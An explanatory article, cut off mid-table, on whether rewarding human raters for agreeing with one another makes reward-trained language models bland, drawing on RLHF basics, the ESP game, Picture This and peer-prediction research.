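# Agreement-based feedback and bland, generic outputs in reward-trained language models

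## From human judgments to a trained model, and the claim under test

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The companies behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude adjust such a model, in part using records of which responses people judged better. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to turn language models into products that ordinary people could use. It also has a reputation for making them dull. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, lists stock phrases, hedging and repetitive, uninformative answers among the common signs of overdone training in early chat models.

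One suspected cause of bland, generic outputs is the way raters are evaluated. Many are paid contractors, and developers often measure the quality of their work by how well it matches someone else's. This gives raters a reason to prefer a safe answer to an unusual one. If enough of them do, a model trained on their choices may come to favour safe answers too, depending on how training uses those choices.

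### The training stages

Training begins with a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text, so it continues a prompt rather than answering it. Lambert prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. The output of Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and ends there.

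The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, is still text prediction, but on example answers that show the wanted behaviour. The standard illustration is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors and fine-tuning on some 13,000 prompts with answers the contractors had written. Such examples teach a model the form of an answer but contain no information about which of two acceptable answers is better.

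Preference data supply that information. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so 33,000 prompts produced far more comparisons. Other developers show two responses and ask how strongly the rater prefers one of them, though according to Lambert they commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. A win means only that the rater preferred one response to the other, and both may be wrong or both excellent.

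Raters cannot score every response that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict their judgments. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual bridge between such numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. r_A and r_B are the responses' scores, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as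 possible. The error for each pair is −log P(winner beats loser), which is large whenever the loser has the higher score.

The formula does not represent a rater's reasons. If one contractor picks response A because they like it, and another dislikes it but picks it because they expect colleagues to, both choices produce the same record and have the same effect on the scores.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximise

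E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response from the model in training, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. E is the average over many prompts and responses. The model in training, treated as a set of probabilities for all possible responses, is π, and π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage started. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over responses from π, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to raise its score.

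Suppose the reference model tells four jokes, each a quarter of the time. A trained model that does the same has a divergence of zero. One that always tells the first joke has a divergence of log 4, about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the penalty for this complete loss of variety is 0.14 points of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is meant to keep the model among responses that the reward model can score accurately, and to preserve diversity. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), optimises the same objective by training directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

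Developers now seldom run these stages only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes developers continually updating the preference data and reward models. They have also added other sources of reward. Lambert says that recipes in 2026 include automatic checks of mathematics and code, training on the outputs of specialist models, and AI judgments in place of human ones. Human raters therefore account for a smaller part of training than they did in 2022. The leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. Lambert also associates preference training above all with style, and blandness is largely a matter of style.

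### A generic answer and a narrow set of answers

People who complain about blandness often conflate two faults. A response is generic if it would fit many prompts and so contains little specific to the one it answers. The responses to a single prompt lack diversity if they hardly differ from one another. An extreme lack of diversity is called mode collapse, where the model's outputs concentrate on a few responses although many would be acceptable.

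The two faults do occur together. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus (2022) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" several times, with the usual amount of randomness in sampling. Nearly all the answers stated that the question had no single answer. The model often gave its next word a probability above 99%, whereas the base model's replies varied widely. When asked whether AIs are real, text-davinci-002 produced almost the same template. The answer was generic because it served for other questions, and the set of answers was narrow because the same one kept recurring.

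Either fault can also occur alone. Here are two invented models, each with four answers to the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee".

| Generic but varied | Particular but repeated |
|---|---|
| Why did the coffee cross the road? To get to the other side. | The espresso confessed everything. It was under nine bars of pressure. |
| I told my coffee a secret. Now everybody knows. | The espresso confessed everything. It was under nine bars of pressure. |
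| My coffee walked into a bar. It should have ducked. | The espresso confessed everything. It was under nine bars of pressure. |
| What did one coffee say to the other? Nothing. Coffee can't talk. | The espresso confessed everything. It was under nine bars of pressure. |

The jokes on the left differ from one another, but each would work just as well about something other than coffee. The joke on the right depends on an espresso machine, so someone who heard it once would have no reason to call it generic. Only someone who asked again would notice that the joke repeats. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same prompt to illustrate mode collapse. In its example, five requests produce five copies of a joke about a coffee that "got mugged". That pun is worn, but it does depend on a drink that is served in a mug.

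The distinction matters because raters score individual responses, not sets of them. A contractor who ranks nine answers to one prompt does not judge how varied the nine are. Individual responses can therefore improve while the set becomes less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which found that help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

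### Incentive, screening and filtering

Agreement can enter the data through what raters earn, through who gets to rate, or through which judgments the developers keep.

An agreement incentive is a payment or score that a rater earns for giving the same answer as another rater or the majority. It affects raters while they are choosing an answer. In the ESP game, for example, two strangers scored by typing the same label for a picture, so each had good reason to think about the other player as well as the picture.

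Agreement screening means hiring or keeping raters according to how often they agree with researchers or with other raters. Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' rankings with their own and applied a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. People may pass such a test because their taste resembles the researchers', without guessing what the researchers want. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This is weak evidence against the idea that screening always breeds conformity, because Ouyang and colleagues did not design the comparison to measure the effect of screening. Screening can become an incentive when it continues after hiring. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists removing raters who give too many unexpected responses as one of developers' options, and a rater who knows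 of such a rule has a reason to avoid giving them.

Agreement filtering happens after the raters have finished. Developers keep only the examples on which several raters agree, or only the majority label. This removes minority opinions even if everyone answered sincerely. Suppose three out of five raters prefer response A. With all five votes in the data, the best-fitting gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is about 0.4 points, which corresponds to a 60% preference for A. With only the majority label, the data contain no opposing votes to keep the gap small.

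Some developers don't use these practices. Coyne contrasts InstructGPT with a 2022 project at the AI company Anthropic, in which Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a few whose data were very poor.

### The claim as a chain

For agreement to make trained models bland by the suspected route, four things have to hold:

1. Raters lean towards the answer that they expect others to give.
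2. That answer is the typical one, where typicality means how probable a text is under a base model.
3. The reward model learns the lean from the preference data.
4. Reinforcement learning amplifies the lean, so that the finished model favours typical answers more strongly than the raters did.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Raters may ignore their colleagues and follow their own taste or the written instructions. Or they may try to match one another but settle on something atypical, for instance because the instructions reward an unusual format. The reward model may miss a weak tendency in noisy data. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted about 72% of the preferences of the raters they had learned from and about 70% of those from other raters. A high β may also keep the trained model close to the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion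 in LLMs* reports cases in which models were more diverse than the target data, so training does not always produce narrow outputs.

Bland output can also arise without pressure to agree. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar text because people in general do, so a rater who never considered anyone else's answer would have the same preference. Janus first blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002 but later learned that OpenAI had trained the model by a different method, apparently with the same human feedback data. Reinforcement learning is thus not the only training that can narrow a model's answers. Isolating the effect of agreement would require comparing people who answer the same question with and without a reward for matching others' answers.

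## What people answer when they are rewarded for matching

The best-documented case of an agreement incentive is the ESP game. In 2003 two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University wanted descriptive labels for the images on the web. Search engines relied on the text around a picture, which was often scarce or misleading, and labelling by hand was tedious and expensive. The two designed an output-agreement game, in which two players who cannot communicate see the same item and score when their answers match. People played for fun, and the labels were a by-product. Other researchers later studied what the players typed, so the game offers direct evidence on the first two links of the chain: whether people lean towards the answer they expect from others, and whether that answer is the typical one.

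### The ESP game and its labels

*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes an image-labeling game in which a server paired players at random and told them nothing about their partners. Both players saw the same image, and each typed a series of guesses without seeing the other's. Once both had typed the same word, even at different times, they scored and moved on to the next image. In one example, for a picture of a bag, the first player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", the second types "handbag" and then "purse", and "purse" becomes the label. Each pair had two and a half minutes to label 15 images, with a large bonus for finishing the set, and could skip an image only if both players asked to.

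The instructions were to "think like each other" and type the same word, not to describe the picture. Two strangers who share only an image can do that most easily by typing something about it. When a picture appeared again, the game showed a list of taboo words that earlier pairs had agreed on, and the new pair had to match on a different word.

In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, a little over four per image. More than 80% of the players came back on another day, and 33 of them played over 1,000 games each, which takes more than 50 hours.

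Since the players were trying to earn points, von Ahn and Dabbish checked whether their labels had anything to do with the pictures. They drew ten labels at random, among them "dog", "stamp" and "Witherspoon" (the actress), and looked at the images filed under each. Every image fitted its label. They then showed 20 images to 15 people who had not played and asked for the six words that best described each one. For every image, their words included at least five of the six labels from the game, and the three words they gave most often were all among the game's labels. Another 15 people looked at 20 images with the first six labels for each. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they found only 0.1 labels per image that had nothing to do with the picture.

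Rewarding agreement therefore produced correct labels without payment. The tests were less demanding about how informative the labels were. Fifteen people giving six words each can produce up to 90 different words for an image, and a label counted as covered if just one person had typed it. The comparison also didn't count words that people used but the game had missed, such as the name of a building or the make of a car.

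### Labels that a program could guess

Google licensed the ESP Game and launched its own version in 2006 as Google Image Labeler. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) examined the labels on about 14,500 images and found much repetition. Of the 496 images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man", and of the 85 labelled "clouds", 68% were also labelled "sky". Colours made up over 10% of the words on the taboo lists, and "black" accounted for 3.3% of all labels. Players tended to type "building" where they could have typed "terraced house".

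Robertson and colleagues blame the scoring. A player may recognise the tree in a picture as an oak, but a partner is much more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green", so entering "oak" is a waste of time. All four words are correct, but an image search engine gains little from another picture of a tree. At the time, Microsoft's image search returned 150 million results for "car", so another picture correctly labelled "car" was of little use, whereas one labelled "talbot 1923" might have been useful.

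To show how little the later labels added, they wrote a program that played the game without access to the image. It used only the taboo list, and predicted the next label from the way words had occurred together on other images. For each candidate word t and taboo list T, it calculated

P(t | T) ∝ P(t) × ∏ P(s | t)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(t) is the share of all labels that are t, and P(s | t) is the probability that a word s was already on an image's list when t joined it. The program multiplies the values of P(s | t) for every s on the current list. This assumes the listed words are independent of one another given t, which is false but makes the calculation possible with limited data. Because many pairs of words are rare, the program also blends each P(s | t) with the overall frequency of s, which gets a weight of 85%.

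Suppose, for illustration, that "sky" is on 5% of all lists, 60% of the lists to which "clouds" was later added, and 1% of those to which "guy" was later added. After blending, P(sky | clouds) is 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 13%, and P(sky | guy) is about 4%. Seeing "sky" on the taboo list therefore triples the odds of "clouds" relative to "guy", despite the heavy blending. In one real game, the program was given "car" and "suv", entered "wheels" and "vehicle", and matched its partner on "truck".

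Robertson and colleagues ran the program for 205 games against randomly assigned human partners. It found a match on 69% of the 1,335 images, and on 81% of the 1,105 that had a taboo list. It typed about four words per image. The matching word was typically the second or third that the human had typed, so matches seldom came by chance at the end of a long list.

The two percentages also imply that the program did badly on the 230 images without a taboo list, matching on about one in ten. With no list, it could only guess words that are common everywhere, so a person had to look at the picture at least once before the program could do well. Its success shows that people's later labels were largely predictable from the earlier ones, but not that a player that couldn't see the images could have labelled the web from scratch.

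The same probabilities measure how much information each label added. A label to which the program had assigned probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a label with a probability of one half carries one bit, and each further bit halves the probability. The first label on an image carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth 7.5, which correspond to probabilities of about one in 590 and one in 180. The program could still match so often because it had several tries and because a few very surprising labels raise the average. If all 4,958 words in the data had been equally likely, each label would have carried 12.3 bits.

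Players thought of less obvious words later in the round. Given the taboo list, a player's first suggestion carried 8.7 bits of information on average, the second 9.4, and those from the fifth onwards 11.7. A word became a label only if both partners typed it, and a match ended the round, so much of what people noticed in the pictures never reached the database.

Google had tried to correct this by awarding between 50 and 150 points for a match, depending on how specific the word was. Robertson and colleagues considered the difference too small. A word worth 150 points is a better first guess than one worth 50 only if it is at least a third as likely to match, and a specific word often isn't. Their program chose the same first word in 95% of cases whether it played for the most matches or the most points. The points also didn't depend on context. For example, "red" adds little to a picture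 already labeled "sunset" and "sky", but more to one labeled "face" and "nose".

### Why the common word pays

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, Jain and Parkes (2013) worked out mathematically what the original scoring encourages. In their model, each image has a fixed set of relevant words, some more common in English than others. A player first chooses whether to make a low effort and draw words at random from the most common part of the set, or make a high effort and draw from the whole set. Either way, common words are more likely to come up than rare ones. The player then decides what order to type the words in.

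The model's players have what Jain and Parkes call match-early preferences. They would rather match on their first word than on their second, and late rather than not at all, but they do not care which word they match on. This fits the original game, which rewarded every match equally and gave pairs an average of ten seconds per image.

Suppose the relevant words are "tree", "leaves" and "oak", with relative frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%. In the full model each player thinks of several words, but one word each is enough to show what effort does. A player who makes high effort thinks of the three words with exactly those probabilities. Low effort rules out "oak", which leaves "tree" with a probability of two thirds and "leaves" with one third. If both players make low effort, the chance that they think of the same word is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%. The other combinations follow in the same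 way:

| Chance of a match | Partner makes low effort | Partner makes high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Player makes low effort | 56% | 50% |
| Player makes high effort | 50% | 46% |

Low effort gives a player a better chance of matching, whatever the partner does, because high effort sometimes produces "oak", which the partner seldom has. Jain and Parkes attach no penalty to high effort, so low effort's advantage doesn't come from saving work.

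The order of typing works similarly. Suppose each player thinks of two of the three words, and the partner types the more common one first. If a player has thought of "tree" and "oak", opening with "tree" brings an immediate match 92% of the time, because that is the chance, with these frequencies, that the partner has also thought of "tree". Opening with "oak" never brings an immediate match, because a partner who has thought of "oak" always types it second.

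Jain and Parkes prove that low effort, with words typed from the most common to the least, is an equilibrium for every distribution of word frequencies, however strongly the players prefer early matches to late ones. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Unless all words are equally common, the equilibrium is also strict, meaning that a player who alone departs from it does worse. Low effort is also the better reply to a partner who makes high effort and types common words first, so two players who both began that way would each have a reason to switch to low effort. That reason disappears when all words are equally common. If "tree", "leaves" and "oak" each have a probability of one third, a player has a one-in-three chance of matching a high-effort partner with either level of effort.

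The result holds on average, so a player who follows the strategy will sometimes do worse than with a different word order. If one player has thought of "tree" and "leaves" and the other of "leaves" and "oak", the first would have matched sooner by opening with "leaves". But players can't see their partner's words in advance, and "tree" is more likely to match.

The theorem depends heavily on several assumptions. Both players must rank the words in the same order of frequency, but they can disagree about the exact frequencies. They also do not change their plans partway through an image, which Jain and Parkes defend by arguing that a failure to match reveals little about the partner's strategy. The model assumes that every word in the set is relevant to the picture, so it cannot explain why the labels were true. The theorem shows that typing common words first is stable once both players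 do it, but not that real players reasoned their way to that strategy. Common words come to mind most easily, so someone who typed whatever occurred to them, without thinking about their partner, might produce much the same list.

### Matching on something other than the common word

The reward itself does not favour common words. Jain and Parkes show that when all words are equally common and both players make the same effort, any fixed order of words that the two share is an equilibrium. Frequency matters in the ordinary game because two English-speaking strangers both know which words are common. Another shared rule could work just as well.

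Von Ahn and Dabbish recognized that a large group of players might agree to type "a" for every image. They relied on random pairing to make this difficult, and proposed matching players with recordings of earlier games if it happened anyway. Something similar happened in Google's version of the game. Within weeks of its launch, some players were entering "carcinoma", "forbearance" and a handful of other odd words regardless of the picture, and these scored even though they were neither typical nor true answers. The players had learned the words from their partners' guesses, which the game displayed at the end of each round. Google stopped this in early 2007, partly by filtering out the words.

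Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that output-agreement games elicit common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. The answers need not be truthful reports of what each person has seen. A player who recognises a rare orchid gains nothing by naming it unless the partner also recognises it and expects the player to name it.

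How specific the answers are should therefore depend on who is playing. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected most players shown a photograph of a professor to type "man", "woman" or "person", but thought that students at the professor's university might type the name. They proposed separate rooms for players with a shared interest, such as art, where players might label a painting with its title and the name of its painter. They had not tried this when they wrote. If they were right, pairing strangers contributes as much to generic answers as rewarding agreement does.

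### Matching compared with simply naming

The ESP data cannot show how much of the blandness came from the incentive, because everyone whose labels went into the database was playing for matches. Von Ahn and Dabbish also had people describe 20 images without playing for matches, and the words these people used most often were all among the game's labels. This suggests that some of the blandness comes from how people ordinarily describe images.

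In *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) gave students at the University of East Anglia a series of categories, such as flowers or animals. For each one, students tried to name the same member as an unseen partner. Whether they won money depended on their answers in one category, announced only at the end. The most common answers were rose for flowers, dog for animals, apple for fruit and Ford for car manufacturers. Averaged over 16 categories, two students picked at random had a 45% chance of having given the same answer.

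Nine months later, other students at the same university named members of the same categories with no reward for matching. The chance that two of them agreed was 21% when they were told simply to "choose an example" and 12% when they were told to choose their own favourite. The incentive thus seems to have at least doubled the rate of agreement. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two groups were separate samples with different instructions, but the gap is large, and the ESP game lacks a comparison of this kind.

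The experiment also indicates how students chose their answers when they were rewarded for matching. Students asked for the best-known member of each category agreed 42% of the time without any reward, nearly as often as those who were trying to match. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues estimated which mixture of seven rules best reproduced the answers of the students who were trying to match. "Choose an example" and "choose the best known" each received about a third of the weight. The rest went to the most frequently mentioned member and the one most similar to the others, while personal favourites and the odd one out received none. The estimates for single categories vary a good deal (for colours, favourites had a weight of 44%), so the exact shares are unreliable. Still, they fit the suspected mechanism well, because students who stood to gain from agreement set aside their favourites and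 named typical members.

That supports the first two links of the chain for one kind of task. When students in the same experiment chose from a list of five options for each category, the chance of a match was slightly lower, at 41%, and the estimated weight of personal favourites rose from zero to 34%. People evidently follow different rules when they choose from a list than when they have to come up with an answer themselves.

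Rating a language model's responses is more like choosing from a list than like playing the ESP game. ESP players could type any word they liked, and nobody asked them which word was best. The scoring led them to words that were true of the picture but gave a search engine little information it could not have predicted. A rater compares two responses that are already written and has to say which is better.

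## When raters choose between two responses instead of naming something

A rater who compares two finished responses picks one of them, and so can't supply a generic answer the way ESP players did when they typed "tree" for every picture with a tree in it. If both responses are specific, the winner is too. An agreement incentive can therefore make preference data blander only when one response is more generic than the other and the incentive shifts raters' choices toward it.

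The closest evidence again comes from games. *Human Computation* (Law and von Ahn, 2011) lists several that applied the ESP game's rule to other tasks, such as classifying music and judging images. Two games from 2009 rewarded players for agreeing on which picture was better.

### Matchin and Picture This

In Matchin, a game by Hacker and von Ahn, players voted for the image they thought their partner would prefer. A player who loved a photograph of a car park but expected a stranger to like a sunset was supposed to vote for the sunset. The votes therefore recorded players' beliefs about other people's taste, and a player's own taste mattered only as a clue to what others would like.

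*Learning Consensus Opinion* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009) describes Picture This, a Microsoft game that asked players for their own opinions but rewarded them for agreeing. Two randomly paired players saw a search query, such as "microphone", and the same images in different orders. Each picked the image that best fitted the query. They started with three images. If they chose the same image, they earned one point per image on the screen, and the next round had one more image, up to nine. If they chose differently, they earned nothing, and the next round had one fewer, down to two. The game ended after two minutes or when the pair reached 100 points. Registered players could exchange their points for T-shirts, software or computer hardware.

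Bennett and colleagues expected players to answer honestly, because a player's real opinion is a good guide to what a partner will pick. In 34 days they collected about 18 million preferences between pairs of images for 427 queries, counting a pick of one image out of five as four preferences. Human partners agreed in about half of their rounds, compared with the 28% expected from random clicking.

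Bennett and colleagues turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models. They compared this ranking with ratings that editors had already given, outside the game, to images for 60 of the queries. Across 27,299 pairs of images that the editors had rated differently, Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are, was 0.67. On the usual definition, this means that the game and the editors put about 84% of the pairs in the same order. Bennett and colleagues describe tau as the share of correctly ordered pairs, which would make it 67%. Where the two rankings differed, the researchers often thought the game's was better because the editors seemed not to know the subject, but they called this impression anecdotal.

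So rewarding agreement did not ruin the preferences. But the comparison is weak evidence about blandness, because the most typical picture of a microphone is usually a good result for "microphone", and a lean towards typical images would have looked like accuracy. There were also many more players than editors, and the players picked favourites instead of giving marks out of five, so the incentive was not the only difference between the two groups.

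The same data allow a rough test of agreement filtering. Bennett and colleagues fitted their models once to all the choices and once to only those on which partners had agreed, then predicted the choices of other players. The Bradley-Terry model's error was 33.4% of the search engine's error when fitted to all the choices and 34.5% when fitted to only the agreements. Two other models also did slightly better with all the data. The full set was about five times as large, which alone may explain its advantage, but discarding the disagreements did not help, even though the test used only choices on which partners had agreed.

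Bennett and colleagues doubted that the design would work as well for text. When time is valuable, players have a reason to decide quickly. That does little harm with pictures, which people can judge at a glance, but a document may need careful reading, and so may a language model's response.

### How matching exaggerates a majority

Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. If they report honestly, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Now suppose the developer pays for agreement, so the raters report what they expect the majority to say, and 90% guess A. The gap becomes ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but the gap is more than five times as large, and so is the reward the model can gain in later training by producing A instead of B.

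In this example, agreement would also rise from 52% between two honest raters (0.6² + 0.4²) to 82% between two raters who guess the majority's choice (0.9² + 0.1²). A developer who used agreement to measure quality would see a large improvement, even though the records would now show only one rater in ten choosing B when four in ten prefer it.

Rewarding raters for agreeing favours generic responses only if raters expect the majority to prefer them. If raters believe that most people would prefer a joke about an espresso machine to one that would suit any drink, the same incentive exaggerates the preference for the espresso joke.

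Raters' expectations about what others prefer depend partly on their own taste. Suppose a rater thinks it equally likely that 60% of people prefer A and that 60% prefer B. If the rater then finds that they like B, they should raise the probability of a B majority from 50% to 60%. The chance that a colleague likes B is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If colleagues report honestly, an honest vote for B has a 52% chance of matching a colleague's vote, compared with 48% for a vote for A.

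A modest hunch about popular taste reverses this. If the same rater had initially thought an A majority three times as likely as a B majority, liking B would only reduce the odds to two to one. A colleague would then prefer A with a probability of 53%, so the rater would do better to vote for A. The same is true for everyone who shares the hunch, whichever response they prefer, so the votes could become unanimous even though 40% of the raters prefer B.

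In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people behave like this for money. Participants recruited online imagined calling at a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to have 20% or 70% M&M's, and the rest of its sweets were gummy bears. Each player secretly received a sweet from the same house, then told a clown which kind it was, and was allowed to lie. Averaged over the two possible houses, 55% of the sweets were gummy bears.

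In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds. In each round, a player earned $1.50 for giving the same report as another player chosen at random, and 10 cents otherwise. The final bonus was the average over all rounds. Players in honest groups could expect 98 cents, while those in a group that always gave the same answer would get $1.50. By the end, 36% of the groups had settled on reporting gummy bears every time, and fewer than 4% had settled on the truth. Nearly all the players who began honestly and then changed strategy switched to gummy bears. Some explained afterwards that they had chosen gummy bears because the others were more likely to have them, though the odds were only 55 to 45.

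Other participants received a flat 90 cents per round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout. These participants also played alone, whereas the groups saw a summary of one another's reports after each round, so the difference between the two results isn't due to the matching payment alone. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, object that the experiment was a game that required no real work, and that ordinary crowd workers don't repeat a task many times with the same partners. Raters who never learn what their colleagues chose would find it harder to settle on a common answer.

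Agreeing is easier when there is an obvious default. Law and von Ahn point out that matching is a poor way to check facts, because two players who always answer "true" will always agree. Picture This avoided one such default by shuffling the images, so that "always pick the first" was no better than chance. But shuffling can't prevent rules based on the content of the answers, such as "always pick the longer one".

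### Agreeing on a cheap cue

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analyse this problem for students who grade one another's essays in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They consider peer prediction, a family of schemes that reward people according to how their reports compare with other people's. The designers of these schemes try to make careful, honest work an equilibrium. But students can see an essay's length, formatting and grammar at a glance, and those who grade by these features may agree with one another more often than those who read the essays.

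Here is an invented example with raters of model responses. A rater who reads both responses carefully picks the one an expert would pick 80% of the time, and the reading costs effort worth 10 cents. Picking the longer response costs nothing and agrees with the expert 55% of the time. A match with a colleague pays $1. If careful raters make their mistakes independently, they match one another 68% of the time, while a careful rater matches a colleague who goes by length 53% of the time. After subtracting the cost of reading, a rater earns, on average:

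| | Colleague reads carefully | Colleague goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reads carefully | 58 cents | 43 cents |
| Rater goes by length | 53 cents | 100 cents |

Careful reading is an equilibrium because a rater who stops while the others continue earns 53 cents instead of 58. Judging responses by length is also an equilibrium, and it pays every rater far more.

A better payment formula cannot rule this out in general. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown consider all schemes that compare reports only with other reports and need no advance knowledge of how people's judgments are distributed. They prove that for every such scheme there is some situation in which everyone would be better off reporting a cue that takes little effort to observe. The proof uses a cue on which raters agree in exactly the same pattern as they do on quality. Since the payments depend only on the reports, raters earn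 as much by reporting the cue as by judging carefully, and they save the effort. The theorem doesn't show that every task has such a cue, or that raters would find it.

*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a shorter account of the work by the same three researchers, argues that students don't need to settle on a single cue, which might be hard for a large class to do without talking. If each student forms an impression from several superficial features, such as length, vocabulary and the presence of references, the impressions may still be similar.

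Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Spot Check Equivalence* that raters can tell much more easily whether a language model's response sounds authoritative than whether it is true. Length and polish are other plausible cues, since neither requires close reading. The idea of raters coordinating on these cues is an inference from the theory. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown wrote mainly about essays, and Xu and colleagues ran simulations, so neither group observed paid raters doing this. Not every cue would produce blandness. Picking the more polished response favours generic text only if the generic response is usually the more polished one, and picking the longer response might favour detail.

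### Checking against a trusted answer

The remedy that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose is to stop paying for matches. The developer checks a random share of judgments against those of a trusted evaluator, pays for agreement on these, and pays a flat amount for the rest. Colleagues' answers then have no effect on anyone's pay. The share p must be large enough to make careful work worthwhile:

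p × (expected reward for careful work − expected reward for using the cue) ≥ cost of effort

In the example, a $1 reward for agreeing with the expert earns a careful rater 80 cents on average for each checked comparison, and a rater who goes by length 55 cents. Careful rating takes 10 cents' worth of effort on every comparison, checked or not, so the developer must check at least 40% of them for the extra 25 cents to cover that effort.

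Paying for matches on the unchecked comparisons raises the number of checks needed, because a group that goes by length earns so much from matching. If p is the share of comparisons checked, a careful group would earn 0.80p + 0.68(1 − p) − 0.10 dollars per comparison and a group that goes by length 0.55p + 1.00(1 − p), so careful work pays better only if p is above about 74%. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under fairly mild conditions, adding any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined never lowers the necessary share of checks. They also used spot checks with flat credit in a large class over three years, and report that the system worked well.

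Xu and colleagues dispute how far this result extends. They attribute it to the assumptions that payments add up across tasks, that the size of the rewards is fixed, and that people who make no effort all see the same cue. If the reward in the example rose to $2, checking 20% of the comparisons would be enough. A developer could also rank raters by their scores and pay them according to rank. In one of their simulations with such a ranking, plain matching motivated moderate effort better than checking 60% of the tasks against known answers. But the simulated raters answered at random when they made no effort, so they had no low-effort cue to agree on. Xu and colleagues accept that such cues remain a potentially strong objection to peer prediction.

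Spot checks are harder to apply to taste. Which joke is funnier has no known answer, so the developer has to use the opinion of someone they trust, which gives raters a reason to match that person instead of one another. Choosing only clear cases for the checks doesn't solve the problem. Picture This included some queries for which a person had verified that one image was obviously the best, and flagged players who picked another as potential cheats. This can catch people who click at random, but someone who always picks the most conventional image would pass.

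### Paying more for the less popular answer

Another approach still rewards matching, but gives larger rewards for answers that are harder to match. Jain and Parkes analysed a version of the ESP game in which players prefer matching on a rare word to matching on a common one and don't care how long it takes. They call these rare-words preferences, and suppose that a suitable scoring rule could produce them. With these preferences, typing common words first is always a mistake. If both players make the same effort, typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium, and neither player would regret it even after seeing the partner's list.

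Making an effort to think of rare words can also become an equilibrium. Jain and Parkes prove this for word frequencies that follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Their result holds if each word earns a fixed number of points more than the next more common word, or at least twice as many points. The designer doesn't know in advance which words are relevant to a picture, so Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and correcting them after more people have played.

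This solution depends on players having several guesses. Someone who tries "oak" first can still match on "tree" a few seconds later, so trying the rare word first only takes more time. A rater who compares two responses has one vote, so the reward for an unpopular choice must make up for the lower chance of a match.

Faltings and colleagues' scheme, the peer truth serum, does this by dividing the payment by the answer's popularity. A rater who gives answer x earns

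c / R(x) if a randomly chosen colleague also gives x, and nothing otherwise,

where R(x) is the share of earlier answers, on similar tasks, that were x, and c is a constant that sets the level of pay.

Suppose raters have chosen the generic answer 80% of the time and the specific one 20% of the time. A rater who prefers the specific answer in the present case takes this as a sign that others may prefer it too, and expects a colleague to choose it with a probability of 0.4, and the generic one with a probability of 0.6. With c set to 1, the expected payments are:

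| | Plain matching | Peer truth serum |
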